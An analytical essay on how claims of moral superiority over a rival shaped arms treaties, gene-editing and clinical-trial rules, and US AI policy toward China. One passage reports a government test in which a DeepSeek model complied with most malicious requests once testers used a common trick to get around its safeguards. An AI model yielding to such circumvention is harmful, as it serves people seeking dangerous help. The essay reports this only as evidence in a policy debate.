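The convention also gave later leaders a standard to appeal to. After the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, Britain and the United States could accuse Gorbachev of breaking a promise. Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive work in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added monitoring. Wampler reports that the Bush administration doubted the monitoring would catch violators and worried about exposing defensive research and companies' secrets.

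### The "evil empire" and the 1987 treaty

By 1983 a large American movement was calling for a nuclear freeze, in which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In *President Reagan's "Evil Empire" Speech to the National Association of Evangelicals*, given on 8 March, Reagan (1983) asked ministers to oppose the freeze. He called the Soviet Union "the focus of evil in the modern world" and warned against the pride of declaring both sides equally at fault. He argued that Soviet leaders recognised no morality except what served their revolution.

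Reagan also told of a young father who had said he would rather see his little girls die believing in God than grow up under communism and lose their faith. The crowd had cheered, and Reagan called it a profound truth. The father preferred a disaster to the rival's victory, which the race models represent as an enmity above 1. Someone who knew only that passage would have expected Reagan to accept enormous risks and reject all agreements.

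But in the same speech, Reagan proposed halving both sides' strategic ballistic missiles and eliminating land-based intermediate-range missiles. He also said that the Soviet record was no reason to refuse to seek an understanding. Most of his objections to the freeze were practical and would have applied even to a rival with better morals: he said it would reward the Soviet build-up, remove Moscow's incentive to negotiate cuts, and be almost impossible to verify.

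The speech also had a domestic purpose. In *Winning the Cold War*, an essay for an advocacy group, Zakheim points out that Congress had refused to fund the new MX missile in late 1982 and was due to vote on it again in May. The freeze movement was strengthening the missile's opponents, many of whom were religious.

In *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter adopted on 3 May 1983, the US Catholic bishops warned Americans to have no illusions about Soviet repression, so they did not draw the moral equivalence that Reagan attacked. But they held that a limit on killing civilians applied to the better side too, whatever its enemy did. They opposed any first use of nuclear weapons, and accepted keeping them as a deterrent only as a step towards disarmament. They also called for a verifiable agreement between the two sides to halt new nuclear weapons, which was close to what the freeze movement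 wanted.

Reagan was slow to change his low opinion of Soviet honesty. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* quotes his December 1985 report, which found that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1963 test ban and other agreements. On 8 December 1987, he and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of these missiles, and the Soviet Union had given up more than twice as many as the United States.

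Historians and former officials disagree about why this happened. Zakheim argues that Reagan had to build up American forces before the Soviets would agree to cuts. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, counters that Gorbachev and other Soviet leaders denied being intimidated by American military power, and argues that American officials were responding to critics of the arms race. Participants' denials and self-praise are not strong evidence. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, see the treaty as the only part Moscow could save of a much larger plan to abolish nuclear weapons. Each account gives a large role to Gorbachev, who was not yet in power when Reagan made the speech and badly wanted to spend less on weapons.

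So condemning a rival did not rule out an agreement with it. Reagan's distrust may even have improved the terms, because it made him insist on inspections. Each country's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles and monitored one of its missile factories. According to the National Security Archive (2019), though, the more intrusive proposals in the 1987 talks came mostly from the Soviet side.

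Nixon signed the biological weapons ban while he was improving relations with Moscow. It had no provision for inspections, and the Soviets violated it on a vast scale. They did carry out the 1987 missile treaty, which Reagan signed despite having called them evil, and which allowed inspections. The comparison is not quite fair to Nixon, because missiles are much easier to count than germs and the Soviet government had changed by 1987. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of having begun to test a forbidden missile in about 2008, and withdrew in August 2019.

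## Biotechnology: the careless rival as a reason to hurry or to hold back

Most safeguards in civilian biology are routine. An ethics committee must approve an experiment on people before it begins. New drugs are tested in phases. A Phase 1 trial gives the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to see whether it is safe, and a Phase 3 trial gives it to hundreds or thousands to see whether it works. Many countries also forbid certain uses, such as starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. Over the past decade, Americans have often described a competitor, usually China, as skipping these steps. Some concluded that the United States should keep its own safeguards, and others that it should shorten them.

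### A second Sputnik

CRISPR is a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In October 2016 a team led by Lu You, an oncologist at Sichuan University, became the first to inject a person with CRISPR-edited cells, which they hoped would attack the patient's lung cancer. Carl June of the University of Pennsylvania predicted that the trial would set off "Sputnik 2.0", a biomedical duel between China and the United States. He welcomed this because he thought competition usually improves the product. Scientific American noted that June was the scientific adviser to a planned American trial, so he had a stake in that competition.

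June's remark was about speed and made no claim about Chinese ethics. Krisch's *First CRISPR Clinical Trial Commences* reported that Lu's team had obtained ethical approval in July, and Fortune (2016) reported that the trial started later than planned because the edited cells grew slowly. The moral version of the argument came in January 2018, when the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "China, Unhampered by Rules, Races Ahead in Gene-Editing Trials". The newspaper had counted at least 86 Chinese patients. The headline had some basis, since a Chinese hospital could approve such a trial itself, while June's trial also needed clearance from federal reviewers.

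Neither version of the careless-rival argument seems to have weakened an American safeguard. Carl June's CRISPR trial did not treat anyone until 2019. The National Institutes of Health stopped reviewing individual gene-therapy trials around then, but it said the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was already doing the same work. Going first did not give China a lasting lead. The first CRISPR medicine to be approved, in 2023, came from a Boston company and its Swiss partner.

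### He Jiankui's babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to copy a natural mutation that protects against HIV. Their father had the virus, but the girls stood to gain little from the edits, because clinics can already keep a father's HIV from reaching his child by washing the sperm. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation, and nobody knew what effects they would have.

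Chinese rules had forbidden He Jiankui's procedure since 2003, and more than 100 Chinese scientists condemned it as "crazy" within a day or so. Official investigators found that he had forged an ethics review, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The case was therefore weaker evidence that Chinese science had no ethics than it first appeared, though some of the evidence supports a milder version of that charge. Oversight failed, and the website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, briefly celebrated the births before deleting the article.

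He Jiankui had also trained in the United States. Several American scientists knew of his plans and did not report them, and his former doctoral adviser at Rice University took part in the project. According to MIT Technology Review, his team wrote in its ethics statement about standing out in an increasingly competitive global pursuit of gene editing. The wish to be first therefore explains the experiment better than any national indifference to ethics.

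Both countries then kept or tightened their safeguards. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. The United States has no such crime, but since 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A House subcommittee dropped that ban from a spending bill in May 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks, while the twins' birth was still recent.

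The case did not start a race, probably because few people thought that producing the first gene-edited baby would give a country power over its rivals.

### American money for edited embryos

Since 2025 the companies trying to commercialise embryo editing have been mostly American. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised almost $30 million that year from investors including Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Nucleus Genomics, which Peter Thiel's Founders Fund backs, pays for academic research on editing eggs, sperm and embryos and hopes to sell the technology eventually. These details come from 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

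Two other American companies have closed without publishing a breakthrough. Bootstrap Bio ran out of money, and Manhattan Genomics, originally called the Manhattan Project, broke up after its founders disagreed about where to operate. One of those founders, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in March 2026. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, describes the company's aim as showing that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes outweigh the risks.

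The companies say they want to prevent inherited disease, though 凤凰网 notes that some supporters also imagine using the technology to influence intelligence. Neither aim requires a foreign rival. The American restriction still hinders them, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Preventive had looked at working in the United Arab Emirates. Someone in Beijing could now call California the careless rival. That would be about as fair as it was for Americans to say the same of China in 2018, because a few investors and founders don't represent a country any better than one biophysicist did.

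### A vaccine named after a satellite

On 11 August 2020 Russia approved a Covid-19 vaccine after testing it on 76 people and before starting its Phase 3 trial. Its backers called it Sputnik V, and the head of the state fund that paid for it said Americans would be as surprised as they had been by the satellite's beeping in 1957. The haste drew objections in Russia as well as the West. Russia's association of clinical trial organisations had asked the health ministry to wait.

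Alex Azar, the American health secretary, responded that the point was "not to be first with a vaccine" but to have one that was safe and effective. Four weeks later, on 8 September, nine Western companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, publicly pledged to seek approval only after a Phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective.

The pledge did not mention Russia, and the companies had more pressing reasons for it at home. President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November and had accused FDA officials of delaying it to hurt him. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had asked states to be ready to distribute one by 1 November. In an August poll by STAT and Harris, 78% of Americans worried that politics would drive the approval more than science. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans willing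 to be vaccinated fell from 72% in May to 51% in September, which was a commercial problem for the companies regardless of what Russia did.

The companies would probably have made much the same promise without Sputnik V. The Russian approval gave officials a vivid example of what they were refusing to do and made being first seem slightly disreputable. That helped, but it is hard to find a decision that depended on it.

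Each company also risked less by making the promise because its competitors made it too. None of them had to fear that another signatory would apply after Phase 2 and take the market, and the FDA would see everyone's data. In October the FDA added a firmer safeguard, asking for a median of two months' follow-up after the final dose. The White House had resisted this because it ruled out approval before the election. Pfizer applied on 20 November, and the FDA authorised its vaccine three weeks later.

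Britain had authorised the same vaccine on 2 December. Claims of national superiority could apparently be used to justify speed as easily as caution. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, said Britain had been first to authorise the vaccine because it was a "much better country" than France, Belgium or the United States.

Russia's early approval of the vaccine led to no known medical disaster. An interim Phase 3 analysis in the Lancet in February 2021 put the vaccine's efficacy at 91.6%, although outside scientists later questioned the data. But that month 62% of Russians told the Levada Center, an independent pollster, that they did not want it. Distrust of vaccines and of the government was already high in Russia, so the early approval cannot fully explain this reluctance.

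### The commission's three-year warning

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) to study what biotechnology means for American security. Its 2025 report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, has a section titled "The United States Must Win the Biotechnology Race". According to CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*, the commissioners thought the country had three years to act or risk a setback "from which we may never recover". The National Law Review noted that their recommendations were meant both to keep the United States ahead of China and to slow China down.

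The report's moral claim is that the Chinese Communist Party could be expected to turn the technology into a weapon. The commissioners also wanted the Pentagon to define ethical principles for its own military uses, and they used the contrast with China to argue for this restraint as well as for racing. Their main proposal on regulation was for agencies to create simpler routes to market and exempt familiar products from unnecessary rules. They based that proposal on economics and security, and its merits would be the same if China were a democracy.

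In February 2026, NSCEB (2026) made more specific proposals for medicine: removing barriers to fast Phase I trials, reviewing multi-site trials centrally, and creating a "regulatory sandbox", where products can be tried out under adapted rules.

The U.S. government did not treat the race as its top priority. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) points out that the commissioners finished their report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding and pushed out a quarter of the FDA's staff. Losing reviewers makes it harder to speed up reviews. Fear of China has been more effective as an argument for cutting rules than for funding the staff who apply them.

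### Which protections moved

In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, announced a plan to bring early trials back to the United States. HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026) cites the commission's warning and says that China overtook the United States in its share of Phase 1 trials in 2021. Bollyky (2026) told a House committee that early trials in China run three to five times faster, at a third to half the cost. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says a Phase 1 trial takes nine months in China and up to two years in the United States.

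HHS also says that keeping trials in the country protects Americans with "the world's most advanced regulatory oversight". This is a modest form of moral-superiority framing, and it leads to the odd conclusion that, because American oversight is better and trials are leaving, each trial should get less of it. The reasoning could hold, since a lighter check that companies accept may protect more people than a strict one they avoid by going abroad, but only if the lighter check still catches the dangers.

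Most of the measures are proposals or non-binding advice, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses.

| Change | Protection it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Less manufacturing data before a first human trial | Evidence that the drug is pure and stable | FDA advice, in use |
| Fewer animal studies for some drugs | Warning of toxic effects before anyone takes the drug | Draft guidance, some of it from 2025 |
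| One ethics board for a trial at many sites | Separate review at each hospital | FDA considering a rule |
| Outside institutions help companies prepare applications | Independence of the advice; the FDA still decides | Pilot launched in September 2026 |
| More payments to trial participants | Limits on financial inducements | Request for comments |
| One large trial plus other evidence for approval | A second large trial before sale | Draft guidance |
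| A new, faster route to a first human trial | The usual application, including some animal tests | Needs action by Congress |

The manufacturing change is the most immediate. The FDA no longer expects companies to validate their analytical methods before a first trial, and their early stability data may not have to cover the whole trial. The agency estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months. But FDA (2026) says that companies had been sending more data than they needed. If so, much of the saving comes from clarifying the old rule.

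Judging by HHS's own figures, formal safety review seems to be a small part of the delay. The FDA has 30 days to object to a first trial, which is comparable to the wait in China and Australia. Before that, an average of 380 days passes between a company's request for an advisory meeting and its application. After the review, ethics approval and contract negotiations can add up to 13 months. Speeding up negotiations over a hospital's budget should not make trials less safe, because those negotiations don't protect anyone from a toxic drug.

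The proposal before Congress goes furthest. BioCentury's *FDA proposing pathway to cut time to first-in-human trials* (2026) calls it more ambitious than the policies of China, Australia or Britain, because those countries set tight deadlines for reviewers while the FDA would change the kind of evidence it requires. China's speed does not by itself justify the United States going further than China.

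Evidence on patient safety is thin. DCRI (2026), in a brief from a policy meeting on Phase I trials, credits Australia's fast notification system with a "remarkable safety record". That is encouraging, but Australia has experienced trial sites, and its record provides little evidence about the effect of dropping particular tests. Animal tests are also an imperfect safeguard. In London in 2006, six healthy men suffered organ failure after taking an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at 500 times the dose. This case supports the FDA's doubts about animal tests, but it also shows how badly a first human dose can go when the evidence behind it is wrong.

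It will be hard to tell whether the American changes do harm. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues reported in 2015 that 11,028 healthy volunteers in 394 Phase 1 trials run by Pfizer suffered 34 serious adverse events, and none died. At that rate, a pilot with 500 volunteers would have one or two such events, so even a doubling of the risk could look like chance. Patients with serious illnesses face higher risks, which makes comparisons harder. The MRCT Center (2026), a clinical-trials research centre, asked the FDA to judge the pilot on participants' safety as well as on speed, and warned that the outside institutions could have conflicts of interest.

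Several of these changes had motives other than competition with China. The FDA had already proposed the single ethics board in 2022, and most federally funded research now works that way. The FDA's leaders had justified relying on one large trial by citing better science. An FDA official also cites President Trump's order to remove bureaucratic barriers, which he would have wanted anyway. Chinese competition seems to have turned these projects into a single urgent plan, and it probably had the most influence on the early-trial measures.

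### Three deaths in China

Critics then attacked the secrecy of the Chinese system, whose speed Americans had envied. In the summer of 2026, journalists reported that three people, two of them children, had died in Chinese trials of gene editing and cell therapy. PharmaVoice dates the first death to August 2025 and the third to March 2026. All three were in investigator-initiated trials, which hospitals start themselves and the national drug regulator does not oversee. Cross (2026), in *Three deaths in China shake trust*, notes that many American biotech leaders had wanted something similar.

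On 20 August two members of Congress asked the FDA to reject Chinese trial data unless the agency had inspected the trial site within the previous 12 months. They said Americans rightly expect openness and China often lacks it. They used this contrast with a rival to support a stricter safeguard, though one that would fall on the rival's trials. Caixin (2026) reports that the FDA inspected 46 Chinese trial sites between 2012 and early 2023, so in practice the rule would shut out most Chinese data and benefit American firms that compete with Chinese ones.

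The FDA had already used a similar approach. In 2025 it halted trials that sent American patients' cells to China for genetic engineering, citing informed consent (Serebrov, 2025, *FDA scrutinizing trials sending US patient cells to China*). Consent is a real protection, but national security was probably the stronger motive, because Congress had failed to stop the same trials by other means.

The deaths are serious evidence against the Chinese system as it was then, but they do not show that secrecy is confined to China. In July 2025 the American company Sarepta announced a restructuring without mentioning that a patient in one of its gene-therapy trials had died, and the public learned of the death from journalists. BioCentury's *Thin evidence underpins Congress' probe of China trial consent* (2026) likewise describes the ethical concerns in a related congressional inquiry as not unique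 to China.

China had also changed its rules before the deaths became public. *生物医学新技术临床研究和临床转化应用管理条例* (State Council of the People's Republic of China, 2025), known in English as Order 818, took effect on 1 May 2026. Hospitals must now register trials of gene editing and cell therapy and disclose information about them, and face heavy penalties if they don't. But the order also lets some treatments reach the market without drug approval, which Morgan Lewis (2026) says usually takes five to eight years. Hospitals still may not charge patients until a treatment has passed a first review of safety and efficacy.

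Caixin cites people in the industry who say the requirements have stopped most advanced trials of this type. None of the 93 studies registered by late August involved gene editing. The new rules had been in force for seven weeks on 22 June, when HHS published its plan, which described investigator-initiated trials as a source of Chinese flexibility. Ordinary Chinese drug trials go through a different system and remain fast. But in gene editing, where Americans had talked of a Sputnik moment ten years earlier, the United States was loosening its rules to catch up with China just after China had slowed down.

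## How the argument is used in AI politics

Americans who disagree about most of AI policy tend to agree that democracies must stay ahead of China. They have used this goal to justify both repealing and passing safety rules, and both selling advanced chips to China and withholding them.

### One premise, opposite requests

Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz's statement announcing a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". His argument was about speed, but Vice President JD Vance had brought in values at a summit in Paris that February, when he warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry and that authoritarian regimes were using AI for surveillance and propaganda.

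In the Washington Examiner's *‘Green computing’ and woke AI is a gift to China*, two writers from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued entirely from values. They wrote that Chinese developers have to censor their models, so a Western developer that adjusts a model's answers in the name of fairness gives up the freedom that makes its product better. They feared that "AI safety" of this kind would cede the "moral and technological high ground". They used the duty to behave better than a rival to argue against a safeguard they regarded as censorship.

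OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television in December 2024 that the United States had to lead because its adversaries would use AI too. In March 2025, in its advice on President Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI contrasted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with the Chinese Communist Party's "autocratic, authoritarian AI". It argued that state regulations could undermine national security and offered the federal government a voluntary partnership. According to Transformer, the document mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. The copyright request would make sense for any company that needs data, even without the appeal to democracy.

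In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead in AI, but also that AI could create new threats "unless safeguards are in place".

People who agree that the United States should win the AI race disagree about whether to sell chips to China. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and some of its officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser, defines victory as a world that runs on American technology. He would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than push China to make its own. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) recounts that in the summer of 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan with the tagline "Winning the Race" and also decided to let Nvidia resume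 some chip sales to China.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Trump responded the next day. According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), he allowed for some guardrails but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. He wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins". None of his reported remarks mention democracy, and a Chinese leader could have made the same argument. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also wanted both guardrails and an edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted Congress to act so that development could slow down, but neither he nor Johnson proposed a specific measure.

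### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic has made the moral case at greater length than most politicians. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, the company's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Chhabra (2025) said it mattered enormously whether democratic or authoritarian AI set the world's standard, and asked for stricter controls on chips and the machines that make them.

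Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) sets out the premises in full. The CCP already uses AI to censor speech, and in Xinjiang its security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance against ethnic minorities. Repression has always required people to carry it out, and powerful AI could remove that limit. American models are at least several months ahead. Chinese developers keep up by using smuggled chips, renting American chips in foreign data centres, and training their models on the outputs of better ones, a method called distillation.

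In the first of the paper's two scenarios, the United States blocks these routes and is 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028, which gives democracies time to set the rules. In the second, it leaves them open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind, cheap, and widely used abroad. Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and support for exports of American AI.

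Anthropic uses the moral premise to argue for slowing China, not for loosening rules in the US. It warns that in a close race, companies would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It supports this with signs that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. A US government test found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

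But none of Anthropic's three requests is a safety rule for American developers. A longer lead would give developers time for more testing but would not require them to do any, although Amodei's September proposal would use some of the lead for that purpose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, which lets competitors imitate its products cheaply. However, it says that since September 2025 it has refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. That presumably costs it sales, so it is some evidence that the company believes its own argument.

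| Speaker | Reason to lead | Request | Effect on American safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, January 2025 | America, not China, must lead | Safeguards alongside leadership | Keep or add |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Democratic AI must prevail | Data centres, copyright relief, fewer state rules | Fewer |
| Cruz, 2025 | Beat China | No European-style regulation | Fewer |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Prevent automated repression and a close race | Chip controls, action on distillation, AI exports | None directly |
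| Trump, September 2026 | "Whoever wins AI wins" | No slowdown, unspecified guardrails | Unclear |

### Which rules changed

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country can gain security by giving up oversight. He quotes enough American politicians and companies to establish that the argument is common, but we can't tell from the quotations how many votes it changed.

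The argument is also older than most AI safety rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, prepared notes for a Senate hearing which said that breaking up his company would strengthen Chinese companies. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes companies and security officials using talk of a race to resist antitrust and privacy rules. When people make the same argument against such different rules, it looks more like a pretext than a judgement about any one of them. Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

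California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models before release. A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2024 that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* says large parts of the industry fought even this narrow bill as hard as they could. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of their use. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires companies to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. China was at least as strong a competitor by then, so the law's requirements probably mattered more to him than the race did.

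A 2026 presidential order is the best candidate for a rule that the argument weakened. On 21 May, Trump was due to sign the order, which would have set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before their release. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, according to Lawfare. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and did not want anything to get in the way of the American lead over China.

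News reports give explanations that differ from his. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk of the AI company xAI, and Sacks had all spoken to Trump since the previous night. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) attributes the reversal to this kind of lobbying. According to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), some officials said the reason was that several chief executives could not attend.

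The White House released a version of the order on 2 June, giving the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Record of Record's *Trump postpones AI executive order*, a post on a little-known website, says the earlier draft allowed up to 90. If that is right, the maximum access period fell by two thirds in 12 days. Trump publicly gave China as the reason for the delay, but Musk and Zuckerberg would have had commercial reasons to oppose government reviews even if China had no AI industry. The argument gave Trump a way to explain the delay, but whether it also persuaded him is unknown.

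International texts changed more visibly. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, produced a voluntary code of conduct that included testing AI for biological threats. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the word "safety" does not appear in the G7's 2025 statement on AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gained the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. The earlier texts were also weak. Abiri notes that the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England bound its signatories only to meet again.

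Kraus treats rivalry with China as one cause among several. Trump distrusted multilateral agreements in general, and many Republicans suspected that "AI safety" meant left-wing social policy. France had also changed its position before Trump's election. About 18 months after proposing to regulate general-purpose models, it joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 in opposing binding EU rules on them, so that European companies could "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". During those 18 months, the French start-up Mistral had raised 105 million euros, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, was warning that the rules could kill the company. France's values had not changed in that time, so Mistral probably influenced the shift more than values did. The EU later adopted binding rules despite the three countries' opposition.

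American states also kept legislating. Kraus counts 18 new California laws and cites others in Texas and Utah, and New York later passed the RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53. After Congress failed to block state laws, Trump issued an order in December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework in the name of global AI dominance. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) explains that the order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. Such an order can discourage states from legislating, but it cannot repeal their laws.

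### How much of the lead safety rules cost

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post by a supporter of safety rules, estimates the cost of laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Testing whether a model could help with a mass-casualty attack might cost a company $25 million, a thousandth or less of the $25 billion to $75 billion it might spend training a next-generation model. People at AI labs suggested the full cost, including staff time and delay, was nearer 1%. Later demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1%.

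According to the post, the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which amounts to a lead of one to two years. Safety rules that used up 2% of American computing power would reduce that ratio to about 9.8. By the same conversion, the lead would shrink by three to six days.

These are informal estimates, and they do not cover every kind of rule. A company required to wait before each release could lose months of sales, though it could go on developing its next model. The post expresses more concern about a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, because it burdens the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI. China hopes to win by applying AI widely, even with somewhat weaker models.

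Chip sales matter far more on this measure. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that unrestricted sales could cut the American advantage to about twofold. Someone mainly concerned about China's progress would probably fight those sales before fighting SB 53, yet Sacks opposed safety regulation and favoured looser chip controls. His position is consistent if winning means spreading American technology around the world, but a testing law for a handful of large developers would hardly slow that either.

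### China as the responsible power

Chinese officials also claim to have the better values, emphasising openness and cooperation. At the UN Security Council in 2023, China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and building "exclusive small clubs". In July 2025 Beijing published a plan for global AI governance that describes AI as a public good. After Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, also quotes an academic who objected to using governance to lock in an existing lead.

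This position suits a country that is behind, because shared technology would help it catch up. It is also hard to reconcile with China's domestic rules, which require developers to uphold "core socialist values" and keep politically unwelcome material out of their training data. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama worked on a comparison of free-expression policies for AI in six jurisdictions, and China ranked last.

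China may also have relaxed a rule for competitive reasons. In 2023 it dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services before launch, while keeping its censorship and security checks. Abiri interprets this as a response to the pressure of the race, but acknowledges that outsiders can only infer Beijing's motives from its public statements and successive drafts.

Each government can quote the other's claims. Transformer reports that the American AI Action Plan came out just as a meeting took place in Shanghai, where a participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. The Global Times article uses Trump's and Amodei's remarks as evidence that Washington puts containing China ahead of safety. Anthropic cites Chinese military writings and Beijing's spending on AI. Rhodium Group's *The Real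 Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

People who propose cooperation also draw suspicion. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI risk with two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of a lobbying group funded by Meta said that Chinese propaganda was aimed at turning Americans against data centres. In Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, experts called it far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving the opposition.

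### Dogma, race and the meaning of winning

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, criticized Anthropic's paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He objects that the company offers only two futures, American dominance or authoritarian AI. He also doubts that armies could put new AI abilities to use "in weeks", since electricity took decades to transform militaries. China is often slow to adopt technology, and its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. The two countries' industries also overlap, since Perplexity, an American company, lets its subscribers use a Chinese model.

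Ding also mocks the repeated claim that transformative AI is two years away. This is his weakest point, because AI has improved quickly. By April 2026, Anthropic had a model that could find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. Ding allows that self-improving AI might spread faster than electricity did, but gives the possibility little weight.

Governments may be able to use AI for repression before it spreads through the wider economy. A security service has one employer, a large budget and no need to make a profit, and in Xinjiang it has already used these tools. Anthropic's strongest point is that a government which no longer needs many people to watch and arrest the rest has less reason to fear that they will refuse. This can be true even if China never overtakes the United States, so an American lead might not prevent this kind of repression. Models a year or two behind the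 best may be good enough for surveillance.

Ding is unconvinced that a large American lead would make AI safer, and he cites the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. But the sentence he quotes is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead. Their model supports Anthropic's position on the size of the lead, because a bigger lead leaves room for more caution, at least when everyone knows who is ahead. However, chip controls that doubled the lead would make AI no safer if they also doubled the enmity. Ding's warning that stricter controls will undermine cooperation on safety is a reason to worry that they would increase enmity too.

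*Yellow Techno-Peril*, a peer-reviewed article, objects instead that talk of an AI arms race revives old racist fears of Asia. In this account, commentators present the contest as a clash between civilisations, which makes cooperation seem impossible, and treat Chinese people as extensions of their government. Americans spoke in similar terms about Japan's car industry in the 1980s. The article relies on a close reading of American media coverage, which can identify such language but cannot measure its effect on policy. Some of the language is crude. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quotes an executive of the defence contractor Palantir telling investors that "we are at war with China".

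Criticism of the CCP need not be racist, and many of the people the party has repressed are Chinese. Americans made much the same criticisms of the Soviet Union in 1949, so this kind of hostility does not depend on race, though race can intensify it. Anthropic says its concern is with the party and that it respects the Chinese people, but that distinction is harder to keep in practice. Its ban on Chinese-owned customers depends on where the owners are headquartered, regardless of what a particular company has done. The United States also has a selfish reason to be careful, since 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China, according to figures Abiri cites.

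It is also unclear what winning the AI race would mean. Biden's officials had AGI in mind, Sacks means market share, and Trump has not explained what he means. According to Transformer, China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy, so the two countries may be pursuing different goals. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and prefers to speak of a continuing contest for advantage.

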